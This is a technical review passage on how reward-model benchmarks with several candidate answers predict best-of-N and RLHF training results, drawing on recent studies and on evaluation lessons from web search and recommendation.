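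Language models that see all four answers together can also make errors because the order of the answers affects their choice. A reward model that scores each answer separately can't make this kind of error. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.4 picked the right answer on 86.0% of 300 Factuality prompts when it judged once. Combining seven judgments with the answers in different orders raised this to 91.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 86.3% to 89.7%.

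### Best-of-N selection and training give different winners

To check the benchmark against actual use, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt. The prompts came from seven other tests, covering mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction following. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their *RewardBench 2* scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

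That is a strong result, but it depends on which models and answers are compared. Malik and colleagues took the answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak open model, because stronger models got most of their 16 attempts right, which left reward models little to choose between. The correlation is also higher because the reward models vary widely in quality. Across the 17 whose published figures allow a check, *RewardBench 2* scores correlate with best-of-16 results at 0.92, but at only 0.66 without three models that Malik and colleagues deliberately trained on reversed preferences. The benchmark is less informative for choosing among decent models, as developers usually do.

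Malik and colleagues also used these 17 reward models to train Tulu with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that repeatedly adjusts a model toward answers with higher rewards. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | *RewardBench 2* | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu lineage, matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
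| Tulu lineage, other training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu lineage, reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lead on *RewardBench 2* and at selecting answers, but they barely improved the policy when used to train it. The nine reward models in the first row produced almost equally good policies, although their benchmark scores differ by 19 points. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same model lineage as the policy, and they advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

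"Lineage" here refers only to differences in later training, since Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same Llama base model. The experiment used three Llama-based reward models and one policy, so it can't show how general the effect is, though the effect persisted when Malik and colleagues changed how strongly PPO keeps the policy close to its starting point.

A possible reason comes from a related experiment on 977 prompts with answers from eight models, where reward models tended to rank their own base model's output higher than other reward models did. A reward model from a different lineage than the policy may therefore pull the policy toward an unfamiliar style. Best-of-N selection would be less affected by this preference because it can only return answers the policy already writes.

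### Eight answers in full order

*RewardBench 2* never compares its three wrong answers with one another. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap for questions about images and videos with a benchmark called MR²Bench. Its image part has 240 prompts, split equally among visual questions, reasoning and safety. Eight models, from the small LLaVA-7B to GPT-5, answered each prompt, and people ranked all eight answers from best to worst. The ranking gives 28 ordered pairs per prompt, compared with three for a *RewardBench 2* prompt with one right answer.

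The main results use less of this information. Yang and colleagues drew four of the eight answers at random and measured how often the judge's top choice was also the one people ranked highest. This best-of-4 accuracy has a chance level of 25% and ignores the order of the other three answers. They also calculated the share of correctly ordered pairs and Kendall's tau, but reported these only for videos.

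| Judge | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.1% | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1% | 52.3% |
| Yang and colleagues' reward model | 62.5% | 50.7% |
| Molmo2-4B, which they trained it from | 61.7% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.8% | 49.9% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 52.9% | 46.7% |

The standard error is about three points for images and two for videos, so small differences in score are unreliable. GPT-5 has a clear lead on images, but it also wrote one of the eight answers. If people usually ranked that answer near the top, a judge that favours its own style would score well without judging quality. A wide range of answering models makes this problem worse, because a judge can get many pairs right by recognising the stronger model.

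The video part has 497 questions, and its ranking comes from separate judgments on pairs of answers. The 1,116 crowdworkers made about 94,000 comparisons between answers from 19 models. Nineteen answers make 171 pairs per question, or about 85,000 across all questions, so most pairs got only about one judgment. The judgments often formed loops, in which answer A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Yang and colleagues removed preferences until no loops remained, which cut the number from 57,998 to 45,036, covering about 53% of all pairs. A sorting procedure then ordered all 19 answers, so it had to fill in the other pairs. Some follow from the remaining preferences (if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C), but others may be arbitrary.

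The video results also allow a check on the one-in-four calculation. The four reward models that give each answer a numerical score order 73.8% to 77.4% of pairs correctly. If the best answer's three comparisons were independent, cubing these figures would give best-of-4 accuracies of 40% to 46%. The measured accuracies are 47% to 51%, with each model four to eight points above its predicted figure, which is consistent with the argument about shared scores. The check is approximate because the pair figures also include comparisons that don't involve the best answer.

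A developer who tests reward models only on pairs of image answers may pick one that is worse at choosing among four. Yang and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-VL-4B to score each answer alone and another to read all the answers together before scoring them. Scoring alone did better on all three image benchmarks built from pairs, by 2.3 to 4.1 points. Scoring together did better on MR²Bench, which uses sets of four, by 9.2 points for images and 6.9 for videos. It also did better on a video benchmark of pairs, so the number of answers isn't the only factor.

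### Full orders, levels and partial orders

A full order has to put one answer above another even when people see no real difference. If the two best answers to a prompt are equally good and the annotator in effect picks one at random, even an ideal judge will match the label only half the time. If this happened on 40% of prompts, the highest attainable best-of-4 accuracy would be 80%. Several quite different judges score close to 50% on the videos in MR²Bench, which could mean that the task is hard, that the labels are noisy, or both. Measuring human accuracy on the same questions would help to distinguish these explanations. Lambert and colleagues report that annotator disagreement limited accuracy on older preference data to between 60% and 70%.

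Graded levels let equally good answers share a level, as the two taps on "Subscribe" do in BBBench. They also show whether the best candidate is any good, since an Optimal action advances the task on any page, whereas the first of four ranked answers may still be useless. Grading a long list also takes less work than ranking it. Thirty-one candidates need 31 labels per annotator, but a full order covers 465 pairs, and even an efficient sorting method needs at least 113 comparisons in the worst case.

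Sorting answers into levels hides the differences within each level. If a strong policy produces eight answers that all belong in the top level, the labels can't show which reward model chooses best. A full ranking can, if people agree on the differences. Level labels are also less reliable when the boundaries between levels are unclear, as the doubtful Suboptimal labels on the YouTube page show.

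*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) ranks answers only partially, leaving unclear pairs unordered. The benchmark has 842 instructions with about five constraints each, such as a word limit or a required format. Annotators check every answer against every constraint. One answer ranks above another only if it meets all the constraints that the other meets and at least one more. If answer A meets the first two of three constraints, B only the first and C only the third, then A ranks above B, but C is not ranked against either. Simply counting the constraints met would have put A above C, even though C meets a constraint that A fails.

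The annotators then reviewed these preferences and kept the 71.2% that both reviewers judged correct. On average, an instruction has seven answers, and the benchmark includes a preference for only 11 of about 22 possible pairs. All the answers to an instruction come from one language model, as in best-of-N selection, so they differ little in style.

Ranking these answers is much harder for reward models than finding one right answer among four. Skywork's model, which led *RewardBench 2* in 2025, has an average Kendall's tau of 0.133 on *IF-RewardBench*. Without ties, that means it orders about 57% of pairs correctly. It scores 66.3% on Precise instruction following in *RewardBench 2*, which would require ordering about 87% of pairs correctly if the three comparisons were independent. The two benchmarks use different prompts, and many in *IF-RewardBench* include earlier conversation or standing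 instructions, but Skywork's tau is only 0.153 even on single questions. *RewardBench 2* compares an answer that obeys a rule with three that break it, while two answers in *IF-RewardBench* may both break several rules and differ only in whether they obey one other rule.

General language models do better. Gemini 3 Flash reached a tau of 0.513 by comparing the answers two at a time, and Chen and colleagues report 0.524 for their procedure-following judge. When Wen and colleagues supplied the list of constraints and asked for a verdict on each, Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.609 and people who had not worked on the labels reached 0.755.

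## Do tests with more candidates predict better results in use?

On BBBench, GUI-Critic-R1 ranked actions worse than chance, yet it nearly matched BBCritic-7B on live phone tasks. A detailed test can therefore be a poor guide to results in use. To find out which tests predict those results, researchers score several reward models on each test, then use each model to select answers or train a policy. A test is useful if the models that do well on it also give better results when used this way.

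So far, tests with more candidates predict best-of-N results somewhat better than tests with single pairs, provided the candidates are varied. The evidence that they better predict training results is weaker, partly because training depends on the gaps between scores, which ranking tests don't measure.

### Ten reward models with corrupted labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind *IF-RewardBench*, built ten reward models for such a comparison in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. All ten started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and trained on the same set of about 105,000 preference pairs, but with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model served in turn as the true standard, with the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gives 90 combinations. Because the standard is itself a model, it can score every answer's "true" quality without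 human labelling.

The policy, also Llama 3 8B Instruct, answered 2,733 prompts from *RewardBench*. Wen and colleagues improved its answers with two methods, best-of-N selection and PPO training. For best-of-N selection, they used 1,280 samples per prompt, far more than developers normally use.

Let J be the average true reward of a policy's answers. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one available:

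regret = (J of best policy − J of actual policy) / (J of best policy − J of worst policy).

"Best" and "worst" refer here to policies within a fixed distance of the starting policy. Nobody can compute this for a language model, since it would mean finding the best possible policy, so Wen and colleagues use a stand-in:

share of gain kept = (J after optimizing the imperfect reward − J at the start) / (J after optimizing the true reward − J at the start).

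For example, if a policy starts with an average of 1 and reaches 3 when optimized for the true reward but only 2 when optimized for the imperfect one, the share of the gain kept is 50%. Landesberg's recovery measure is calculated the same way, but with a random pick as the starting point. Wen and colleagues write of correlations "with regret", but they calculate them with this share, where higher is better. A positive correlation therefore means that reward models with better test scores kept more of the gain.

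### Five answers instead of two

The table gives Spearman correlations between the ranking by test score and the ranking by share of gain kept. A Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Test and measure | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers, accuracy | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Five answers, accuracy over all pairs | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
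| Five answers, Kendall's tau | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| Five answers, true rank of the top pick | 0.650 ± 0.018 | 0.675 ± 0.022 |
| Five answers, NDCG | 0.655 ± 0.032 | 0.658 ± 0.039 |
| Five answers, Chatterjee's ξ | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |
| Five answers, calibration error | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |

Every ranking measure predicts results better with five answers than accuracy does with two, by 0.015 to 0.042 for best-of-N and 0.016 to 0.046 for PPO. NDCG gives more weight to the top of the list but predicts no better than plain accuracy over the same five answers. Calibration error is nearly useless as a predictor.

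Chatterjee's ξ has the highest correlation in both columns. With the answers in order of true quality, it adds up the changes in the reward model's rank from each answer to the next. For five answers, a perfect ranking and a perfectly reversed one both score 0.5. This probably did no harm here because all ten models learned from related labels, but a developer could not rely on ξ to detect a critic that ranks answers backwards.

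The figures after the ± signs show how much the correlation varied when Wen and colleagues drew new answers to the same prompts 64 times. If they are standard deviations, an average over 64 draws has a standard error one-eighth as large, and the gain from using five answers instead of two is at least four standard errors. So the average gain is real for these ten reward models. But a developer builds only one test, and the best-of-N gain of 0.021 is only about half the usual variation between two-answer tests. The drop in variation from 0.039 to 0.015 may be more useful, because it makes a five-answer test less likely to give a misleading result through an unlucky choice of answers.

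The ± figures don't include uncertainty from the choice of reward models. Even with 90 independent combinations, a correlation of 0.65 would have a standard error of about 0.06, and these combinations aren't independent because they reuse the same ten models. But Wen and colleagues again found a benefit from more answers when they replaced the policy with Qwen2.5-7B.

Other choices affected the correlations more than the number of answers did. Scores on the original *RewardBench* pairs correlated with best-of-N results at 0.753, higher than any measure on five sampled answers, but with PPO results at only 0.610. Wen and colleagues found that the correlation also depends on where the two answers rank in the true order. The most informative pairs combined a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO, perhaps because PPO training pushes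 the policy toward answers near the top.

How well accuracy predicts results also depends on the test prompts. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.610 with best-of-N results on maths, while accuracy on the other categories had correlations of only 0.244 to 0.343 with those results. For PPO, even accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of just 0.145 with results on maths.

PPO results also seem to vary between experiments. In Wen and colleagues' main experiment, which has no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the correlation between accuracy and PPO results is 0.610. In a later experiment with the same reward models, the correlation without the penalty is 0.484. Wen and colleagues don't explain this difference, which is several times the gain from adding three answers. In the later experiment, a moderate penalty raised the correlation to 0.669.

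### Equal numbers of answers and equal labelling budgets

The tests in the table differ in size, since five answers to each of the 2,733 prompts make 2.5 times as many answers as two per prompt. Wen and colleagues therefore also compared tests with the same total number of answers. Having more answers per prompt was still generally better than having more prompts, but the advantage shrank as the total grew.

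A fixed number of answers still doesn't mean a fixed cost. Putting five answers in order takes up to seven comparisons even with an efficient method, so 7,000 comparisons could cover 7,000 prompts with one pair each or 1,000 prompts with five ordered answers each. Wen and colleagues simulated this trade-off with annotators who make mistakes:

P(annotator prefers answer i to answer j) = 1 / (1 + exp((rⱼ − rᵢ)/0.5)),

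where r is the true reward. An annotator picks the better of two answers 73% of the time if their rewards differ by 0.5, and 55% of the time if they differ by 0.1. At equal budgets, more answers per prompt still predicted best-of-N results better, although on small budgets the benefit faded quickly as the number of answers grew. For PPO there was no clear advantage.

More answers give a better estimate of how well a reward model orders answers, but this can predict results only as far as the order determines them. Wen and colleagues work through a simple case in which the learned score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. They solve it numerically, but it also has an exact solution:

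share of the apparent gain that is real = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½)).

At 60% accuracy, about 10% of any rise in the learned score is a rise in true reward. The share is half at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90%. The ten reward models didn't follow this pattern, so a developer would need to know more than their accuracy. When the standard was the model trained on unflipped labels, the true reward hardly fell as best-of-N drew more samples. When the standard was the model trained on 15% flipped labels, the true reward fell noticeably for nearly all the imperfect copies, including some with similar accuracy.

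Flipped labels are also a mild fault because they make a reward model noisier, while public reward models can share a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

### More answers help if they differ

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 public reward models on mathematics, where they could check the answers. They compared 16 ways to build a test from the same 500 problems.

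Their measure of results in use is related to regret. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem and plotted two curves against the number of answers, one for the quality of the answers the reward model picked and one for the quality under ideal selection. The degree of overoptimization, γ, is the area between the curves divided by the area under the ideal one. It is 0 for a perfect selector.

The table gives r², the squared correlation between test scores and γ. The two columns are for different policies, the maths specialist MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and the general-purpose Llama 3 8B Instruct.

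| Right answers | Wrong answers | To get credit | MetaMATH | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, written by a person | 1, from an early GPT-4 (*RewardBench*) | win the pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1, from a random model | win the pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 3 restylings of one answer | beat all three | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 3, from random models | beat all three | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 9, from random models | beat all nine | 0.94 | 0.80 |
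| 1 | 9, from random models | credit for each pair | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 3, from random models | every right above every wrong | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Increasing the number of varied wrong answers from one to three and then to nine raises r² for both policies. But three restylings of a single wrong answer predict far worse than one wrong answer from a randomly chosen model. The range of mistakes in a set of candidates limits how informative the set is. This also matters for BBBench, where two candidates are sometimes taps on the same button.

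Scores on the *RewardBench* pairs predict almost nothing about results in use. People wrote the correct answers, which average 219 tokens (word fragments), while machine-written versions of the same solutions average 407. A reward model can use length and style to tell human from machine writing without checking the mathematics.

RewardMATH, an earlier benchmark, gives reward models one right answer and nine wrong ones for each problem. *AceMath* (2024) reports that many models with over 95% accuracy on *RewardBench*'s maths pairs scored between 20% and 37% on RewardMATH, where guessing would give 10%. A model that got each of nine independent comparisons right 95% of the time would still score 63%, so the larger number of comparisons can't explain the whole drop. The comparisons must also be harder. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), which introduced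 RewardMATH, found that RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of optimized policies, while *RewardBench* scores correlated only weakly.

With only 14 reward models, an r² of 0.82 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.94, so the rise to 0.92 for one policy could be chance. The rise is more convincing because the other policy shows the same pattern, though both results use the same reward models. Kim and colleagues also measured γ by best-of-N selection, so a high r² in the table mainly shows that a test predicts best-of-N results.

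In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the strict rule, under which the right answer must beat every wrong one, predicts γ and best-of-N results better than giving credit for each pair, but it predicts PPO results less well. One benchmark design had an r² of nearly 0.9 with γ but 0.74 with PPO results, while the design that best predicted PPO results had an r² above 0.83 with them. Kim and colleagues suggest that a stable signal matters more for PPO than ranking the best answer first. They warn against building a benchmark to match γ alone.

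They also tested the design with three right and three wrong answers outside mathematics, using nine reward models and best-of-16 selection. For code, it predicted results better than *RewardBench* and RM-Bench did. For safety, its rank correlation with results exceeded 0.6, but the linear relationship wasn't significant.

### Trained policies judged by human votes

The studies described so far use a reward model or an answer key as the truth, while *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses human judgments. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy on a reward that reflects human preferences. The paper's benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One contains 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 language models, with votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. The other contains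 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers from the same model, and a program checks whether each answer is right.

To see which part predicts results, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Llama generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the answer it scored highest was paired with a worse answer, which was drawn at random from the other 15. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. They put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena along with three untrained models and collected 12,190 votes.

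| Reward model | Accuracy on right/wrong pairs | Arena score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| No further training | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
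| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

The margins of error on the Arena scores are about ±10 points. Four reward models clearly improved the policy and four others barely changed it, even though all nine ranked high on *RewardBench*. Among these models, *RewardBench* scores correlated negatively with Arena scores.

Accuracy on the human preference pairs was the best predictor. Frick and colleagues report that their best overall measure had a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena scores, which rose to 0.80 when they emphasized each reward model's weakest kinds of prompt. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. Spearman and Kendall correlations calculated on the same preference data had almost no relationship with the Arena scores.

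These two correlations don't measure how a reward model orders answers to one prompt, so they are weaker evidence against ranking measures than they first appear. Frick and colleagues used each reward model to rank the 20 language models by how often it preferred their answers, and compared that ranking with the human one. A reward model could rank the 20 language models correctly from their average quality and still often choose the worse of two answers to a given prompt. Frick and colleagues similarly explain that accuracy counts each preference separately, while a ranking of 20 models averages thousands of preferences.

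The part with 32 answers per prompt allows a fairer comparison. Accuracy on right/wrong pairs and AUC over all 32 answers predicted the Arena scores better than three measures based on best-of-N selection did. Of the two, AUC was more consistent across subjects. So more candidates may also have helped a little here, provided the measure used all of them and not just the top pick.

None of these measures predicted the votes as well as accuracy on human preferences did, but the measures being compared differ in both the number of answers and the kind of label. The preference pairs and the Arena scores both record what Chatbot Arena users like. A person may prefer a well-presented answer that a program would correctly mark as wrong.

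With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared more than 70 combinations of measure and subject, and the best of so many will look good partly by chance. Removing a single model can also change a correlation substantially. In the table above, the correlation between accuracy on right/wrong pairs and Arena scores falls from about 0.60 to about 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B.

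Frick and colleagues caution that DPO and PPO may also need different things from a reward model. DPO uses only which answer in each pair scored higher, so the gap between the scores has no effect. In PPO, the size of that gap can determine how fast the policy learns.

### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

Suppose a policy writes only two answers to a prompt, A and B, each half the time, and A is better. A third answer, C, is nonsense that the policy never writes. Two reward models each order the three correctly and use most of a scale from 0 to 1.

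| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 |

Any test based on order gives both models full marks, and best-of-N would pick A with either one. Training, however, works by making answers with above-average reward more likely. If the policy chooses A with probability p, the push toward A is

push = p(1 − p) × (score of A − score of B),

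which is 0.0025 for model 1 and 0.125 for model 2. The policy learns 50 times faster at the start with model 2. Rescaling the scores to a common range doesn't help model 1, because it has spent nearly the whole range on the gap between B and C.

Razin, Wang and colleagues, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, generalize this with the variance of the reward, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy. In the example, the variance is 0.000025 for model 1 and 0.0625 for model 2. They prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

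V^(−1/3),

where V is the variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. A variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result applies to any reward one cares to measure, including true quality, and it doesn't depend on how accurate the reward model is.

Razin and colleagues also prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which true quality takes arbitrarily long to rise, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which it rises quickly. The inaccurate model can work by scoring one good answer far above the rest, which it ranks wrongly. The policy then moves to that answer, at a speed that depends on how often it already produced it. This proof applies to a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. They also prove that the reward model that improves one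 policy faster can be the slower one for another policy, because scores that are far apart on one policy's answers may be close together on another's.

They tested this with a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, and treated the reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

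| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy, policy's answers | Accuracy, dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one imperfect reward model did better than ArmoRM, the reward that defines true quality in this experiment. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because an imperfect reward stops improving the answers sooner and can eventually make them worse.

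After one pass, the increase in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models because it comes from six models, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate and slow. Among the five they trained in the usual way, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rise together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

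High variance alone isn't enough either. In another experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but true quality didn't rise as much because the model was inaccurate.

A test that looks only at the order of candidates, as BBBench does, would not reveal the problem with model 1, however many labelled candidates it included. Measuring variance requires no labels, only the reward model's scores for a sample of the policy's own answers. How much variance matters also depends on the training method. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same prompt, and its standard form divides the rewards by their spread within that group. This would largely cancel the difference between models 1 and 2, but it would also magnify any noise in model 1's scores.

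Razin and colleagues confirm that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N selection. This is the clearest reason to expect ranking tests to predict the results of selection better than they predict the results of training.

### Validation studies from 2025 and 2026

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. It has 2,830 pairs of answers written by Gemini 3 Flash. In each pair, one answer follows the user's known wishes and the other deliberately avoids them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for general quality. The best judge tested, also Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly about 75% of the time.

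Ma and colleagues then used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and PPO training with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B. A larger language model scored the results against each user's wishes. The policy averaged 0.136 before any selection or training.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
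| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The Spearman correlation with the benchmark is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues call this a strong correlation, and it is higher than the 0.03 to 0.14 they found for two older personalized benchmarks. But with only six models, a random order would reach 0.37 or more about one time in four. InternLM2-1.8B scored lowest on the benchmark but came second in both uses. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90, so these results don't show whether the benchmark predicts performance in use well or badly.

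Ma and colleagues also report an NDCG of 0.92 for the order of the six models. On their formula, random orders average 0.70, and orders with the best model first and the rest at random average 0.94. The high score therefore comes from placing the best model first. Their confidence intervals cover each model's accuracy on the benchmark, not the correlation across the six models.

The PPO results look unstable. The policy trained with Skywork-V2-8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on questions about society, where the untrained policy scored 0.14. Repeating the training several times for each reward model would show how much of the ranking is due to chance.

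*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) has a larger sample of 17 reward models, used for GRPO training on prompts in several languages. Scores on its own benchmark of cultural awareness, CARE, explained more than 60% of the variation in the trained policies' results (r² above 0.6), while scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual test, explained less than 10%. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that the test should resemble the task.

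*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives more direct evidence on this point by comparing accuracy on the prompts used for training with accuracy on *RewardBench 2*. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* was much worse at predicting which reward model would produce the better policy, and it correlated negatively with the results. The extra candidates in *RewardBench 2* did not make up for unfamiliar prompts. Malik and colleagues had already found that both pair-based benchmarks and their own can predict poorly when the reward model and the policy come from different lineages.

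Some reward models write out their reasons before they choose an answer, and testing those reasons may predict results in use better than testing the choice alone. *R-Align* (2026) finds that the share of right choices only weakly predicts the trained policy's results on three benchmarks. On one of them, HelpSteer3, a stricter score that also checks the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with those results. A model that picks the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's length, will probably reward the same feature in wrong answers during training.

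A fixed test also can't account for changes in the policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026) checked its reward on 25,600 of the policy's own answers in each training run. The reward separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.956, compared with 0.943 for a more conventional judge, and its probabilities were about twice as close to the true rate of right answers. It also ranked answers to the same prompt better. The trained policy improved less than one would expect from these figures, because neither reward gave it much to learn from in some groups of answers. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, even a perfect judge of correctness would give them the same score.

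## What search and recommendation learned about missing labels and small candidate sets

Researchers in web search and recommendation met these problems long before anyone built critics for phone agents, because their systems rank very long lists. In MS MARCO, a public test, search systems must find an answer to each query among 8.8 million web passages. Recommendation catalogues have tens of thousands of items in academic work and often many millions in industry, as Rendle notes in *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling* (2019). Nobody can label every entry in lists this long for even one query or user.

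Recommendation has a further difficulty because its labels come from whatever people happened to do. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, explain that records of purchases or views usually contain no negative entries, so an entry is either 1 or missing. A missing entry can mean that the user disliked a film or never came across it.

### Degrees of relevance and pooled judgments

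Search researchers also started with binary labels. At TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, assessors marked each document as relevant or not, with a very low threshold for "relevant". In *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) objected that this gives a system as much credit for finding a fairly relevant document as a highly relevant one. They proposed measures that add up graded gains down the ranked list. One of these, now known as NDCG, divides the total by that of the ideal order. They tested the measures on TREC results for 20 queries, using new relevance judgments on a four-point scale. BBBench uses much the same design, with four quality levels and NDCG scores.

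Graded judgments take work, so TREC limits them by pooling, which Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) describe in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*. The organizers merge the top results from every competing system, perhaps ten or more from each, and assessors judge only the merged set. Even with three results per system, a query often needs dozens of judgments, so a TREC experiment usually covers dozens of queries rather than thousands.

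Pooling concentrates labels on the documents that affect the results, but documents outside the pool usually count as irrelevant. If a new system finds an excellent document that no earlier system ranked highly, it gets no credit. Commercial search companies avoid this by judging new results as their systems return them.

A pooled test of phone critics would label the actions that several policies propose on each page. It would need fewer labels than BBBench and would leave out most of the absurd candidates, such as opening an app with no name. But someone would have to add labels whenever a new policy proposed an unlabeled action.

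### How a sample of wrong items can reverse a comparison

Recommendation researchers often save computing time by testing a system on a small set of items. They hide an item that the user is known to like, draw about 100 other items at random, and have the system rank them all together. The test assumes, without checking, that the other items are wrong. Rendle lists studies that drew 100 items from catalogues of between 4,000 and 2 million.

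*On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (Krichene and Rendle, 2020) shows that this shortcut can reverse the ranking of two systems. Repeating the draw doesn't help, because even the averages over unlimited draws can put them in the wrong order.

Suppose a system ranks the liked item at position r among n items. Of the other n − 1 items, r − 1 rank above it, so a randomly drawn one does so with probability

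p = (r − 1) / (n − 1).

If the test draws m items independently, the number that rank above the liked item has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. Therefore

sampled rank = 1 + Binomial(m, p).

If a system ranks an item 100th out of 10,000, a random sample of 99 other items will contain, on average, only about one that ranks above it, and 37% of such samples will contain none. In those samples, the item looks like the system's first choice, even though a user would have to scroll past 99 others to reach it.

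The damage is greatest for measures that emphasize the top of the list. Reciprocal rank, for example, is 1 divided by the rank of the liked item. On the full list, an item in second place scores 1/2 and an item in 100th place scores 1/100, a ratio of 50. Ranked against 99 sampled items, the same two items average about 0.99 and 0.64, a ratio of less than 1.6.

Krichene and Rendle illustrate the reversal with three invented systems, each tested on five users.

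| System | True ranks of the liked items | Reciprocal rank, full list | Reciprocal rank, 99 sampled | NDCG, full list | NDCG, 99 sampled | AUC, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 | 0.150 | 0.724 | 0.990 |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0.010 | 0.336 | 0.122 | 0.444 | 0.555 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.101 | 0.325 | 0.208 | 0.460 | 0.843 |

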